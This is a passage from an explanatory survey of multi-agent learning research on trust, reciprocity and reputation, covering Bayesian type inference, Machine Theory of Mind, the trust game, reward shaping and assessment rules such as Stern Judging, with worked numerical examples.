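rounds remain, where T is the temptation payoff and S the sucker's payoff. For the donation game above, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5 on this scale, and the formula reduces to 2 + 5/δ. With δ = 0.1, that is 52 rounds, so in a game of 100 rounds the selfish player imitates tit for tat for at least the first 48. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so the imitation may last much longer. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in experiments with people and found that it appeared to predict their behaviour well.

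During the imitation, the partner's belief stays at exactly δ, because both kinds of player would have made the same moves. The imitator in the worked example is easier to suspect only because it cooperates in every early round, while the steady cooperator defects at random in a tenth of them. If the imitator did the same, the agent would go on thinking the steady cooperator six times as likely, however long the record became.

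### Evidence that separates the types

To tell a patient imitator from an honest peer, the agent needs evidence from a situation in which they would act differently, such as the final round of an earlier game. If a witness reports that the peer cooperated in that round, the agent can rule out an imitator that always betrays its partner at the end. This works only if the peer had no reason to care about the report. Otherwise, an imitator might cooperate to protect its reputation, just as the chain store fights in one town because rivals in other towns are watching.

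A deliberate test may help with peers that respond to the agent. Some of the methods that Albrecht and Stone review calculate whether a test is worthwhile from what the agent would believe after each possible reply and how much that would improve its later choices. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 has a peer that either always cooperates or plays tit for tat. The agent defects once, then cooperates in the next round while it observes the reply. If the peer plays tit for tat, the agent loses 1.7 points compared with steady cooperation. If the peer always cooperates, the agent can defect from then on and gains 9.1 points. The test is worthwhile if the probability of an unconditional cooperator is above 0.16. If the responsive peer might never forgive a defection, the loss is 17.9 points instead of 1.7, and the probability has to be above 0.66. The agent would learn nothing from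 the same test about the patient imitator, which goes on cooperating whatever the agent does.

### Machine Theory of Mind

In these examples, someone has to write the list of types and choose the priors. Researchers have also trained neural networks to infer types from examples of behaviour. Albrecht and Stone report that in 2007 Lockett and colleagues trained one network to estimate a peer's mixture of known types from its actions, and another to choose moves using that estimate. Later systems also removed the need for a list of types.

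Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network they called ToMnet to watch other agents and predict what they would do next. The name refers to theory of mind, people's ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. ToMnet has three parts:

- The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds the vectors together.
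- The mental state net summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the current situation, and outputs the probabilities of the agent's next action and of other events, such as which object it will pick up.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the three parts together on many different agents, so the network's weights encode what the agents have in common. These weights serve as the prior, and the character vector records how one agent differs from the rest. The character net adds its vectors for past episodes together, so it loses the order of those episodes, as a count does.

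The observed agents moved around grids of 11 by 11 squares. In the simplest experiment, each agent had five possible actions and chose among them with its own fixed probabilities. In some populations the agents nearly always repeated one action, and in others they varied a lot. After seeing an action once, an observer who applied Bayes' rule would expect the agent to repeat it with probability 0.96 in one of the repetitive populations and 0.25 in one of the varied ones. ToMnet learned to predict nearly as well as this observer for the population it was trained on, but did worse on agents from other populations.

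In another experiment, the agents collected objects, and a fifth of them were penalized so heavily for moving that they usually took whatever was nearest. If an agent made a long detour to reach an object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek out that object again. If it took the nearest object, the prediction was less confident. The same inference applies to cooperation, because a peer that cooperates when it could gain a lot by defecting gives stronger evidence of its character than one that cooperates when it would gain nothing by defecting.

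Rabinowitz and colleagues then studied agents that had learned by reinforcement learning. Some couldn't see the grid, some could see it but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 others. It predicted best when it had both the character net and the mental state net. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. One group followed walls clockwise and the other followed them anticlockwise.

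The best-known experiment tested whether ToMnet could predict the behaviour of an agent with a false belief. The agent saw its favourite object, left to complete another task, and then returned for it. In some trials the objects changed places in the meantime. If this happened out of the agent's sight, it headed back to the old location. ToMnet, which saw the whole grid, largely predicted this even when its training had included no such changes, although it somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent. This ability could matter for judging trustworthiness, since a peer that gives a wrong answer may be misinformed rather than careless or dishonest.

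ToMnet only observes other agents, however. Its input covered everything that happened on the grid, and each agent it observed was alone there, with no partner to help or betray. Rabinowitz and colleagues left it to later work to put such a network inside an agent that acts, and to have it distinguish helpful agents from hostile ones.

### LIAM: learning to predict a peer in order to act

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a model of this kind into an acting agent. Their method, LIAM, is for situations in which the agent can't see everything that its peer sees and does. One network, the encoder, reads the agent's own observations and past actions and produces a vector z at each step. During training only, a second network, the decoder, uses z to reconstruct what the peer observed and did at that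 step. Training reduces the average over all steps of

(reconstructed observation − actual observation)² − log Pr(peer's actual action | z).

The first term is small when the reconstruction is accurate, and the second is small when the decoder assigns a high probability to the action the peer took.

The agent's policy takes both its current observation and z as input, so the same observation can lead to different actions with different peers. At the start of an episode, z reflects an average over all the peers in training, and it becomes more specific as the agent sees more. The prediction error is an auxiliary loss, which training reduces alongside the main objective. Unlike an auxiliary reward, it doesn't change the reward for any action, so it doesn't change which policy earns the most reward. Papoudakis and colleagues trained the encoder only on prediction, while the policy learned from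 reward how to use z.

They tested LIAM in three simulated games, each with ten fixed strategies for the peers. In one game, two agents each had to reach the landmark that matched their own colour, but each could see only the other's colour. They had to tell each other their colours using signals with no agreed meaning. After ten steps, the decoder identified both the agent's own colour and the peer's next action with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In one episode, z first indicated the wrong colour and the agent headed for the wrong landmark. The agent sent different messages and observed how the peer reacted, then turned around after about ten steps.

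In all three games, which also included collecting food and escaping from predators, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of an agent that could always see the peer's observations and actions than to those of an agent with no separate model. The agent with no separate model had a memory, so it could have learned to adapt to its peers from reward alone. But LIAM also had access to the peers' private observations during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modeling peers explicitly rather than implicitly. Papoudakis and colleagues also tested a version whose encoder and decoder reconstructed only the agent's own data, and it earned the least of all the versions they compared. LIAM's advantage therefore seems to come from learning about the peer, and not just from having a separate vector.

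Another method compared with LIAM learned to identify which of the ten strategies the peer was using. It did almost as well as LIAM in the colour game, where the strategies were easy to tell apart, but worse in the other two games, where it often couldn't identify them. A vector that describes the peer's behaviour can still be useful when the agent can't identify the peer's strategy. Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM only with the strategies from its training, so their results don't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar peer.

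Later work has changed how these systems represent the peer. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes two successors to ToMnet with the same three-part design. One, Trait-ToM, replaces the vector with "fast weights", network weights that change with the peer being observed. Other researchers have dropped the separate predictor and trained agents to infer a partner's behaviour during play. Language models can now also write a profile of a peer in words.

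### Missing types and peers that learn

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with each other, so it doesn't reveal whether any of them is right. Suppose the agent from the worked example meets tit for tat, which is not on its list, and alternates between defecting and cooperating for ten rounds. The peer cooperates five times, and the agent's belief that the peer is a coin-flipper rises to 0.99. The best response to a coin-flipper is to defect, so the agent defects, and tit for tat soon defects every time as well. A coin-flipper would defect ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries, but the steady cooperator would do so only once in ten billion, so the agent becomes even more certain that it is playing against a coin-flipper.

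An agent could notice the problem by checking how well the type it considers most likely predicts the record, as well as whether that type predicts better than the others. Albrecht and Stone cite pursuit-game experiments by Barrett and colleagues in which an agent performed well without the true types, as long as it knew sufficiently similar ones. Albrecht and Stone also suggest that a type can itself be a model that learns during the interaction, which the agent could use when no predefined strategy fits.

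A theory's predictions can also depend on the choice of types. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a small chance that one player is committed to tit for tat is enough to produce long cooperation. If there is instead a small chance that this player enjoys mutual cooperation, and the other player's motives are known, both defect throughout. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice of the initial uncertainty could produce almost any result, and wrote that nothing in game theory helps the analyst make that choice.

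A peer that is also learning causes a different problem, because the agent's actions change the peer's strategy while the agent is trying to infer it. Suppose an agent correctly estimates that a peer cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and so stops checking its work. If the peer learns from reward, it may discover that defection now goes unpunished and defect more often, which would make the agent's estimate wrong.

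Game theorists have found conditions under which two learners can still come to predict each other. According to Albrecht and Stone, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players' forecasts become arbitrarily accurate if the players give some probability to everything that can actually happen. This condition is hard to meet when the other player's strategy depends on what it is learning. Later work showed that in certain games, players can't all hold correct beliefs and also play optimally given those beliefs. LIAM avoids the difficulty by assuming that peers never change their strategies. Papoudakis and colleagues left two cases for future research, peers that learn and peers that try to deceive the model.

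## Trust learned from payoffs and from added rewards (2018–2023)

LIAM trained one agent among peers that did not learn. Other researchers have let all the players learn from reward at the same time to see whether they come to trust each other. In a simple, repeated two-player game, the players' own payoffs can be enough for trust to develop. In larger games, payoffs alone often failed, so researchers added rewards for fairness, influence and reciprocity.

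### The trust game

In the trust game, a sender starts with some money and decides how much of it to send to a receiver. The experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent measures the sender's trust, and the share returned measures the receiver's trustworthiness.

Suppose the sender has 1 unit and must send all of it or none, and the receiver must return half of what it gets or nothing. If the multiplier is three, the payoffs are as follows, with the sender's first.

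| | Receiver returns half | Receiver returns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender sends everything** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 3 |
| **Sender sends nothing** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

If the two meet only once, the receiver moves last and can't gain anything later by returning money. It gets 3 by keeping the money and 1.5 by returning half, so a selfish receiver keeps it. A sender that expects this gets 0 by sending and 1 by not sending, so it sends nothing. The same holds for any amount sent, because a selfish receiver returns none of it. Both players are worse off than if the sender had sent the money and the receiver had returned half.

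People don't behave this way in laboratory experiments. *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that senders have sent about half of their money on average, and receivers have returned 37 per cent of what they got. With a multiplier of three, senders get back 1.11 for every unit they send, so trusting an average receiver is slightly profitable.

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, worked out how much a sender should send to a receiver whose behaviour is fixed. Suppose the amount sent is multiplied by K, and the receiver returns a share w of the result with probability p and otherwise returns nothing. The sender expects to get back wpK for each unit it sends, so it should send everything if wpK is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. This is Coleman's bet again, with a loss of 1 and a gain of wK − 1. For w = 0.5 and K = 3, the sender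 should send everything if p is above 2/3. Nobandegani and colleagues proved that the rule also holds for some receivers that are more generous to generous senders. Sending them a moderate amount is never best, because sending less also lowers the return on each unit.

In the simulations, a sender chose how much to send, from nothing to everything in steps of a tenth. For each amount, it counted how often the receiver had and had not paid, and used these counts to form a Beta distribution for p, as in the Beta reputation system. Before each round, it drew one value of p from each distribution and sent the amount that would earn the most if those values were correct. This method, called Thompson sampling, leads the sender to try amounts it knows little about, because their draws vary widely. Over 20,000 rounds, senders learned to send nothing when wpK was 0.75 and everything when it was 1.5.

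These senders already knew the multiplier and the share that a paying receiver would return, so they only had to learn how often the receiver paid. The simulations show that a learner can find the right level of trust in a given receiver, but because the receiver never learned, they don't explain why a receiver would be trustworthy.

### Two players learning from their payoffs

Zheng and colleagues let both players learn. Their players took turns as sender and receiver in the game shown in the table, and used a method called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This value is its estimate of the discounted return from taking that action and then choosing well afterwards. Here the state was what the two players had done in the previous round. After each round, the player updates one entry:

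Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)).

Here r is the payoff from the round, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far the latest round replaces the old estimate, and γ is the discount factor. If the payoff is 1.5, the best value in the new state is 5 and γ is 0.9, the value based on the latest round is 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. An old estimate of 2 then rises to 2.4 if α is 0.1, but to 5.6 if α is 0.9.

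Trust became the usual outcome only when α was small and γ was large, so that players retained lessons from many past rounds and also cared about future ones. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, trust first declined. Receivers learned that keeping the money paid more, and senders learned to stop sending it. After about 100 rounds, there was so little money to keep that keeping it no longer had an advantage. Receivers started to return half, senders started to send to receivers that had done so, and each change made the other more profitable. After about a million rounds, receivers returned half regardless of what had happened before, while senders sent money after a return but not after a betrayal.

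The senders had learned a strategy much like tit for tat without a trust score or any reward except their payoffs. But when Zheng and colleagues raised the learning rate α to 0.9, each round almost erased what the players had learned from earlier ones, and trust never developed. Trust also failed to develop when the discount factor γ was 0.1, because a receiver then had little reason to give up 1.5 units now for later transfers. The players acted at random in 1 per cent of rounds, and trust declined steadily as this rate rose.

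Trust also depended on w, the share that receivers returned. Senders needed w to be at least 1/K to avoid losing money. The upper limit was about 0.8, whatever the multiplier, and high levels of trust required w to be below about 0.5. Zheng and colleagues interpret the upper limits as a demand for fairness by receivers, but the players' rewards didn't include fairness, and self-interest can produce similar limits. If a receiver would lose all future transfers by betraying the sender once, honesty earns it more when (1 − w)K/(1 − γ) is greater than K, which means w is less than γ, or 0.9. If it would lose only the next transfer, honesty earns it more when w is less than γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.47. The multiplier cancels out in both cases. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores the alternating roles.

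Trust was probably easier to rebuild in this model because the receiver chose between returning and keeping even when the sender had sent nothing, and both players saw that choice. A receiver could therefore show that it would have returned, without reducing either player's payoff, and senders learned to resume sending when it did. In the ordinary trust game, a sender learns nothing about the receiver from rounds in which it sends nothing.

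### Penalties for unequal rewards

The trust game gives a player only two actions in each role, but in most settings cooperation takes many steps and the benefit comes later, which makes it harder to discover by trial and error. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied two such games, in which five agents on a grid earn 1 point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when there are other apples nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Agents that learned only from their own points did badly, leaving the river dirty in Cleanup and stripping the orchard in Harvest.

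Hughes and colleagues added a penalty for inequality, adapted from an economic model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If an agent has just received r points, its reward is

r − envy · (average amount by which others are ahead) − guilt · (average amount by which it is ahead of others).

The designer chooses the weights "envy" and "guilt". Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so the comparison uses a running total of each agent's points, e ← γλe + r, in which old points gradually fade (λ is a second fading factor).

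Guilt helped in Cleanup, but envy did not. A guilty agent that was ahead could reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, since this produced apples for the others. In groups of five guilty agents, two did most of the cleaning. Envy worked better in Harvest, where a single envious agent could be enough. It fined agents that took too much, so they learned to take less, although the group lost many points to fines.

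When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the penalty helped by giving agents an immediate signal about actions whose harm came much later. These agents need to see everyone's rewards, but they don't need a model of their peers. They don't distinguish a peer that has earned their help from one that is taking advantage of them, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. Guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

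### Rewards for influencing others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what their peers did. The method compares two predictions of a peer's next action. One takes account of what the agent actually did, and the other averages over everything the agent might have done instead. The agent's influence on that peer is

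influence = Σ Pr(peer's action | agent's action) · log [Pr(peer's action | agent's action) / Pr(peer's action)],

where the sum is over the peer's possible actions. It is zero if the peer would have behaved the same way regardless. The agent's full reward is a weighted sum of its own points and its influence on all its peers.

This reward requires a model of how peers respond, and the agent earns more from peers whose behaviour depends on its own. The reward doesn't necessarily encourage cooperation, and a steady relationship of trust would earn the agent almost no bonus. Suppose a peer cooperates with probability 0.9 after the agent cooperates and 0.1 after it defects. If the agent cooperates half the time, both actions have an influence of 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If it cooperates nine times in ten, defecting has an influence of 1.24, while cooperating has an influence of only 0.025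 because the peer already cooperates most of the time.

Jaques and colleagues recognise that an agent can influence others without cooperating, but the bonus increased cooperation in their experiments with Cleanup and Harvest. In one episode of Cleanup, an agent trained for influence gained it by moving only when it was going after an apple, so peers that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had grown.

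In a second experiment, the agents could send each other messages, and they earned the bonus for messages that changed what the listener did. Listeners learned how to act only from their own points, so they had no reason to respond to useless messages. Agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues point out that these agents met repeatedly, so one that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence. Listeners would not have this protection if the agents met only once.

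The first version of the method used direct access to the peers' policies, which an agent would not normally have. In a third experiment, each agent trained its own network to predict its peers' next actions, and used these predictions to estimate what the peers would have done if the agent had acted differently. Jaques and colleagues also tested agents that had this network but no influence bonus. Learning to predict peers improved the agents' results somewhat, and adding the bonus improved them further. The table gives the group's final score for each version and the earlier result for inequity aversion.

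| Reward during training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, with access to peers' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of peers | 392 | 588 |

No version of the influence reward did better than inequity aversion in both games. The version with a learned model, which is the most realistic, had the best score in Cleanup but did worse than inequity aversion in Harvest.

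A high group score can also hide unfair results. Jaques and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the group's total score. In Cleanup, every solution they found that scored more than 20 left at least one agent with a score of zero or below. In Harvest, the group sometimes scored well because one agent had never learned to collect apples, which left more for the others to harvest sustainably. The researchers excluded those runs.

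### Rewards for matching a peer's niceness

Tit for tat is easy to write down when each move is either cooperation or defection, but in Cleanup an agent would first have to work out which of its peers' many small movements count as cooperation. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents to estimate this. One kind of agent, the innovator, learned only from its own points. The other, the imitator, also got a reward for being as nice to others as the innovator was.

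The imitator learns two estimates of its own future return. One, V, depends on the innovator's situation, and the other, Q, also depends on the innovator's action. The niceness of an action is the difference:

n = Q − V.

An action is nice if it makes the imitator better off than it expected to be. The imitator then keeps a running total, N ← γN + n, and receives the added reward

−(own N − innovator's N)².

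The running total works like the Beta system's forgetting factor, but adds up estimated benefits instead of good and bad encounters. It is a simple peer profile that summarises how the innovator has recently treated the imitator, but doesn't predict the innovator's next move.

The imitator rates its own actions with the same network by swapping the two players' positions. This works only if both players have the same possible actions and payoffs, so a buyer could not use it to reciprocate with a seller. Eccles and colleagues also tested imitators that used a hand-written measure of niceness, such as the amount of waste an agent had removed.

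Eccles and colleagues began with a two-player game called Coins. Each coin belongs to one of the players. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin belongs to the other player, that player loses 2. On average, the network gave a niceness of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and about zero to taking one's own, without being given the rule. Pairs with an imitator scored more than pairs of selfish agents, but cooperated less fully than agents using an earlier planning method, which learns a cooperative and a defecting policy in advance and switches between them. Eccles and colleagues think the planning method worked better because its responses to defection were clearer.

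In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators. It learned to go to the river occasionally to clean it, and the imitators joined in. If the innovator stopped cleaning, the imitators would stop too and the apples would run out, so even a selfish innovator had a reason to clean. This cooperation depended on the imitators responding within an episode. When Eccles and colleagues had them copy the innovator's general policy without matching its niceness, the group did no better than selfish agents. In Harvest, the group overharvested early in training but recovered as the imitators learned to recognise sustainable behaviour.

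Eccles and colleagues then took an innovator that had learned to clean and let several copies of it continue learning without imitators. The copies soon cleaned less because they no longer had peers that reciprocated.

### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

A designer may want to help agents learn without changing what is best for them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that does this for a single agent. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets an added reward of

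F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose two players in the repeated donation game get a potential of 2 whenever both cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the first round of mutual cooperation earns each a bonus of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. If they go on cooperating, the bonus in each later round is 1.8 − 2, or −0.2, and these small losses have a total discounted value of −1.8. If one of them defects in the next round, each loses 2 at once, which is also worth −1.8 after discounting. Either way, the players eventually pay back everything they received. In general, the terms cancel until only the potential of the starting state s₀ remains:

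return with the bonus = return without it − Φ(s₀).

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this result to several learners. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others'. The bonus lowers a player's return by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so its best responses don't change, and neither do the equilibria. This is true whether one player or every player gets such a bonus. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds a proof of the converse, that any bonus without this form may change the equilibria of some game.

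The bonus can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The bonus therefore acts like a prior opinion, influencing the players' early choices and thus what they experience.

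Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a game in which the first player can take a safe reward of 9 or continue to a second stage, where both players earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Ordinary Q-learners coordinated on the reward of 10 in 72 per cent of cases. They always did so with a bonus that favoured matching, and never with one that favoured mismatching. With the latter, they took the safe reward and didn't learn to mismatch, because mismatching was not an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko then tried an ordinary bonus of 10 points for reaching the second stage and 30 for mismatching. This made mismatching worth 30 in total and matching only 20, and the players learned to mismatch.

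Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already used a potential-based bonus to encourage cooperation. They took the potentials from Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and otherwise defects. In their game, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When two ordinary Q-learners played each other, the player under study averaged 2.78 a round in the median run, but only 1.51 in the run at the 25th percentile. Giving that player the bonus barely changed the median (2.79) but raised the 25th percentile to 2.25, so it mainly prevented bad outcomes. The bonus did not remove the incentive to exploit a peer that always cooperated. Against such a peer, the player learned to defect and earned nearly 4 a round.

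### Bonuses that change the game

Inequity aversion can remove that reason. In a single round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the other gets −1. If both players have a guilt weight of 0.5 and no envy, the defector's lead of 4 reduces its reward by 2. The table gives the agent's reward in each case.

| Agent | Peer | Without guilt | With guilt |
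|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | −1 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

With any guilt weight above 0.25, the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A potential-based bonus could not have this effect, because in a single round it would change all four rewards by the same amount (assuming the usual potential of zero at the end of the game).

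Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, so the agent has to judge what its peer will do. If the peer cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 3p − 1 from cooperating and p from defecting, so it should cooperate when p is above 0.5. A model of the peer was useless in a single round of the original game, but with guilt the agent needs one to choose well. A selfish peer can exploit an agent that overestimates p.

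The influence and niceness rewards aren't potential-based either, so they can also change the game. The experiment with Eccles and colleagues' innovators suggests that changing the game was essential in Cleanup. Those agents had already found a way to cooperate, but they abandoned it when none of their peers had a reward for reciprocating. An added reward that only sped up learning would have left them with the same incentive to free-ride.

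If the potential in a potential-based bonus were built from a trust score, it would change as the agents learned, which the original proofs did not allow. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) addressed potentials that change during learning. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on that result to reward agents according to changing estimates of how much each contributes to a team.

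Rewarding trust directly can easily encourage too much of it. In the trust game, a receiver that returns half the tripled money half the time gives back an average of 0.75 for each unit sent. With a bonus of 0.3 for each unit sent, the sender would learn to send everything and lose a quarter of its money on average. A potential-based bonus would avoid this, but would give the receiver no new reason to be trustworthy. Later researchers have tried rewards that depend on the peer's behaviour or record, including rewards based on reputation and Zhou and colleagues' reward for naming the reliable peer.

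## Learning to assign reputations and to act on them (2021–2026)

Eccles and colleagues' innovators had a reason to clean the river because the same imitators would respond to them later in the episode. In a large population, two agents may meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Third parties can do so if they know how each agent has behaved. Game theorists call it indirect reciprocity when an agent helps one peer and later receives help from another because of its reputation.

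Indirect reciprocity needs an assessment rule, which turns an agent's actions into a reputation, and a policy for treating peers according to their reputations. Researchers first gave agents a fixed assessment rule and had them learn only the policy. Later they had agents learn both.

### Stern Judging and other fixed rules

In the simplest version, every agent has a good or bad reputation, known to everyone. After an agent decides whether to help a partner, an observer assigns the agent a new reputation based on that action and the partner's reputation. An assessment rule specifies the new reputation for each of the four possible combinations. The table shows four common rules.

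| The agent's action | Partner's reputation | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperates | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defects | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defects | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring bases an agent's reputation only on its actions, so an agent that refuses to help a cheat gets the same bad reputation as the cheat. Agents therefore have a reason to keep helping cheats. Stern Judging assigns a good reputation for refusing to help a bad partner and a bad one for helping. Under this rule, an agent that follows the discriminator policy, cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones, always keeps a good reputation.

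Suppose everyone else is a discriminator with a good reputation. In the donation game, an agent that defects saves c now but loses b in the next round, when its new partner refuses to help. It can restore its reputation by cooperating in that round, so cooperation has the higher return when γ > c/b, which is also the condition for cooperating with tit for tat. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives the same condition and extends it to γq > c/b for partners who learn an agent's reputation only with probability q and otherwise assume it is good. With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, q must be above 0.37.

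In simulations with image scoring, the learners in that work moved from always defecting to the discriminator policy. But they were programmed to defect against bad partners and only had to learn how to treat good ones, so they never faced the choice that makes image scoring unstable.

### What agents learned under fixed rules

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether Q-learners would discover the discriminator policy under Stern Judging. Ten agents played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each. With b/c = 5 and γ = 0.99, cooperation would have been stable once established. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful peers, predicted 70 to 75 per cent of the possible cooperation. The Q-learners cooperated little more than they did under a rule that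 gave everyone a bad reputation. Even at b/c = 10, they reached only about 40 per cent.

Under Stern Judging, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. If nobody responds to reputations, a good reputation brings no benefit, so every agent does best to defect. Anastassacos and colleagues therefore added some agents that always used the discriminator policy. Cooperation among the learners rose suddenly when these fixed agents made up 20 per cent of the population.

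A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. If a fraction f of an agent's partners are discriminators and the rest always defect, a good reputation is worth γfb in the next round, which exceeds c when f is above 0.202. In a group of ten, one fixed discriminator makes up 11 per cent of a learner's possible partners, and two make up 22 per cent.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried an auxiliary reward, which mixed an agent's real payoff with the payoff it would have received from a partner using its own policy. Cooperation rose no higher than 75 per cent, because some agents learned to help only partners labelled "bad". If everyone does this under Stern Judging, everyone is labelled bad and everyone gets help, so the policy works as well as the discriminator policy. But a population divided between the two policies cooperates poorly. When fixed discriminators made up 5 per cent of the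 population, the same reward raised cooperation to at least 90 per cent.

In a harder version, the agents also had to learn the assessment rule. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent, which received no reward for judging well, labelled both players. The learners ended up defecting. When half the population was fixed and the learners also had the auxiliary reward, cooperation reached 80 per cent. In three-quarters of cases, the learners agreed on image scoring rather than Stern Judging.

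In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) had more success with fixed rules. They divided 50 learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5, and let both the assessment rule and the agents' policies treat the two groups differently. An agent that received a donation credited the benefit to its own most recent decision as a donor, which made the value of a good reputation easier to learn.

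At b/c = 10, learners under Stern Judging came close to the levels of cooperation and fairness that theory predicted. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. Under some other rules that should in theory also have worked, learners often failed to reach the cooperative equilibrium. At lower ratios, results depended on how many agents started out as discriminators, even under Stern Judging. The majority also had more influence. If the majority always defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members.

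In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) found that a population of 500 Q-learners could learn to cooperate under Stern Judging or Simple Standing, but ended up defecting under image scoring and Shunning. Under the two successful rules, discriminators and defectors competed at first, and cooperation spread quickly once there were enough discriminators. Stern Judging required fewer discriminators than Simple Standing.

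Chiva Gil attributes the better results partly to the learning algorithm and partly to what the agents observe, which here included their own reputation. Q-learning values an action by its immediate payoff and the value of the next state. If the state leaves out the agent's own reputation, that value is the same after a good action as after a bad one, so the agent can't learn how much a bad reputation will reduce its later payoffs. Agents can therefore learn to use reputations from outcome reward alone, but in these experiments they were given a good assessment rule.

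### LR2: reputation as part of the reward

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents learn to rate each other. In their method, LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), each agent has two neural networks. The dilemma policy decides whether to cooperate, based on the agent's own reputation and its neighbours'. The evaluation policy looks at the neighbours' latest actions and their reputations, and gives each neighbour a rating. An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of the ratings it receives:

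P ← αP + (1 − α) · (average new rating),

where α sets how slowly reputations change. The agent's reward is then

reward = [β + (1 − β)P] · payoff.

At β = 1, reputation has no effect on the reward. At β = 0.5, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff, while an agent with a reputation of zero keeps half. If mutual cooperation yields 1 and defecting against a cooperator yields 1.3, a defector whose reputation has fallen to zero receives 0.65, so it would receive more as a cooperator with a good reputation. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this reward can change which policies are equilibria.

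Ratings influence neighbours only after those neighbours have learned from them, so LR2 trains the two networks in turn:

1. The agents play, and each updates its dilemma policy to increase its reputation-weighted reward.
2. They play again with the updated policies. Each agent then adjusts its evaluation policy according to how its ratings changed its neighbours' behaviour and whether the change benefited it.

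In the second step, the agent compares its payoff from each neighbour with its average payoff from all of them. It also incurs a penalty, with weight μ, for rating a neighbour differently from how others rate that neighbour. The printed formula sums the differences from the average over all the neighbours, which always gives zero. For example, payoffs of 1, 1, 1 and −0.3 average 0.675, and their differences from 0.675 cancel out. Ren and colleagues presumably apply the comparison to each neighbour separately.

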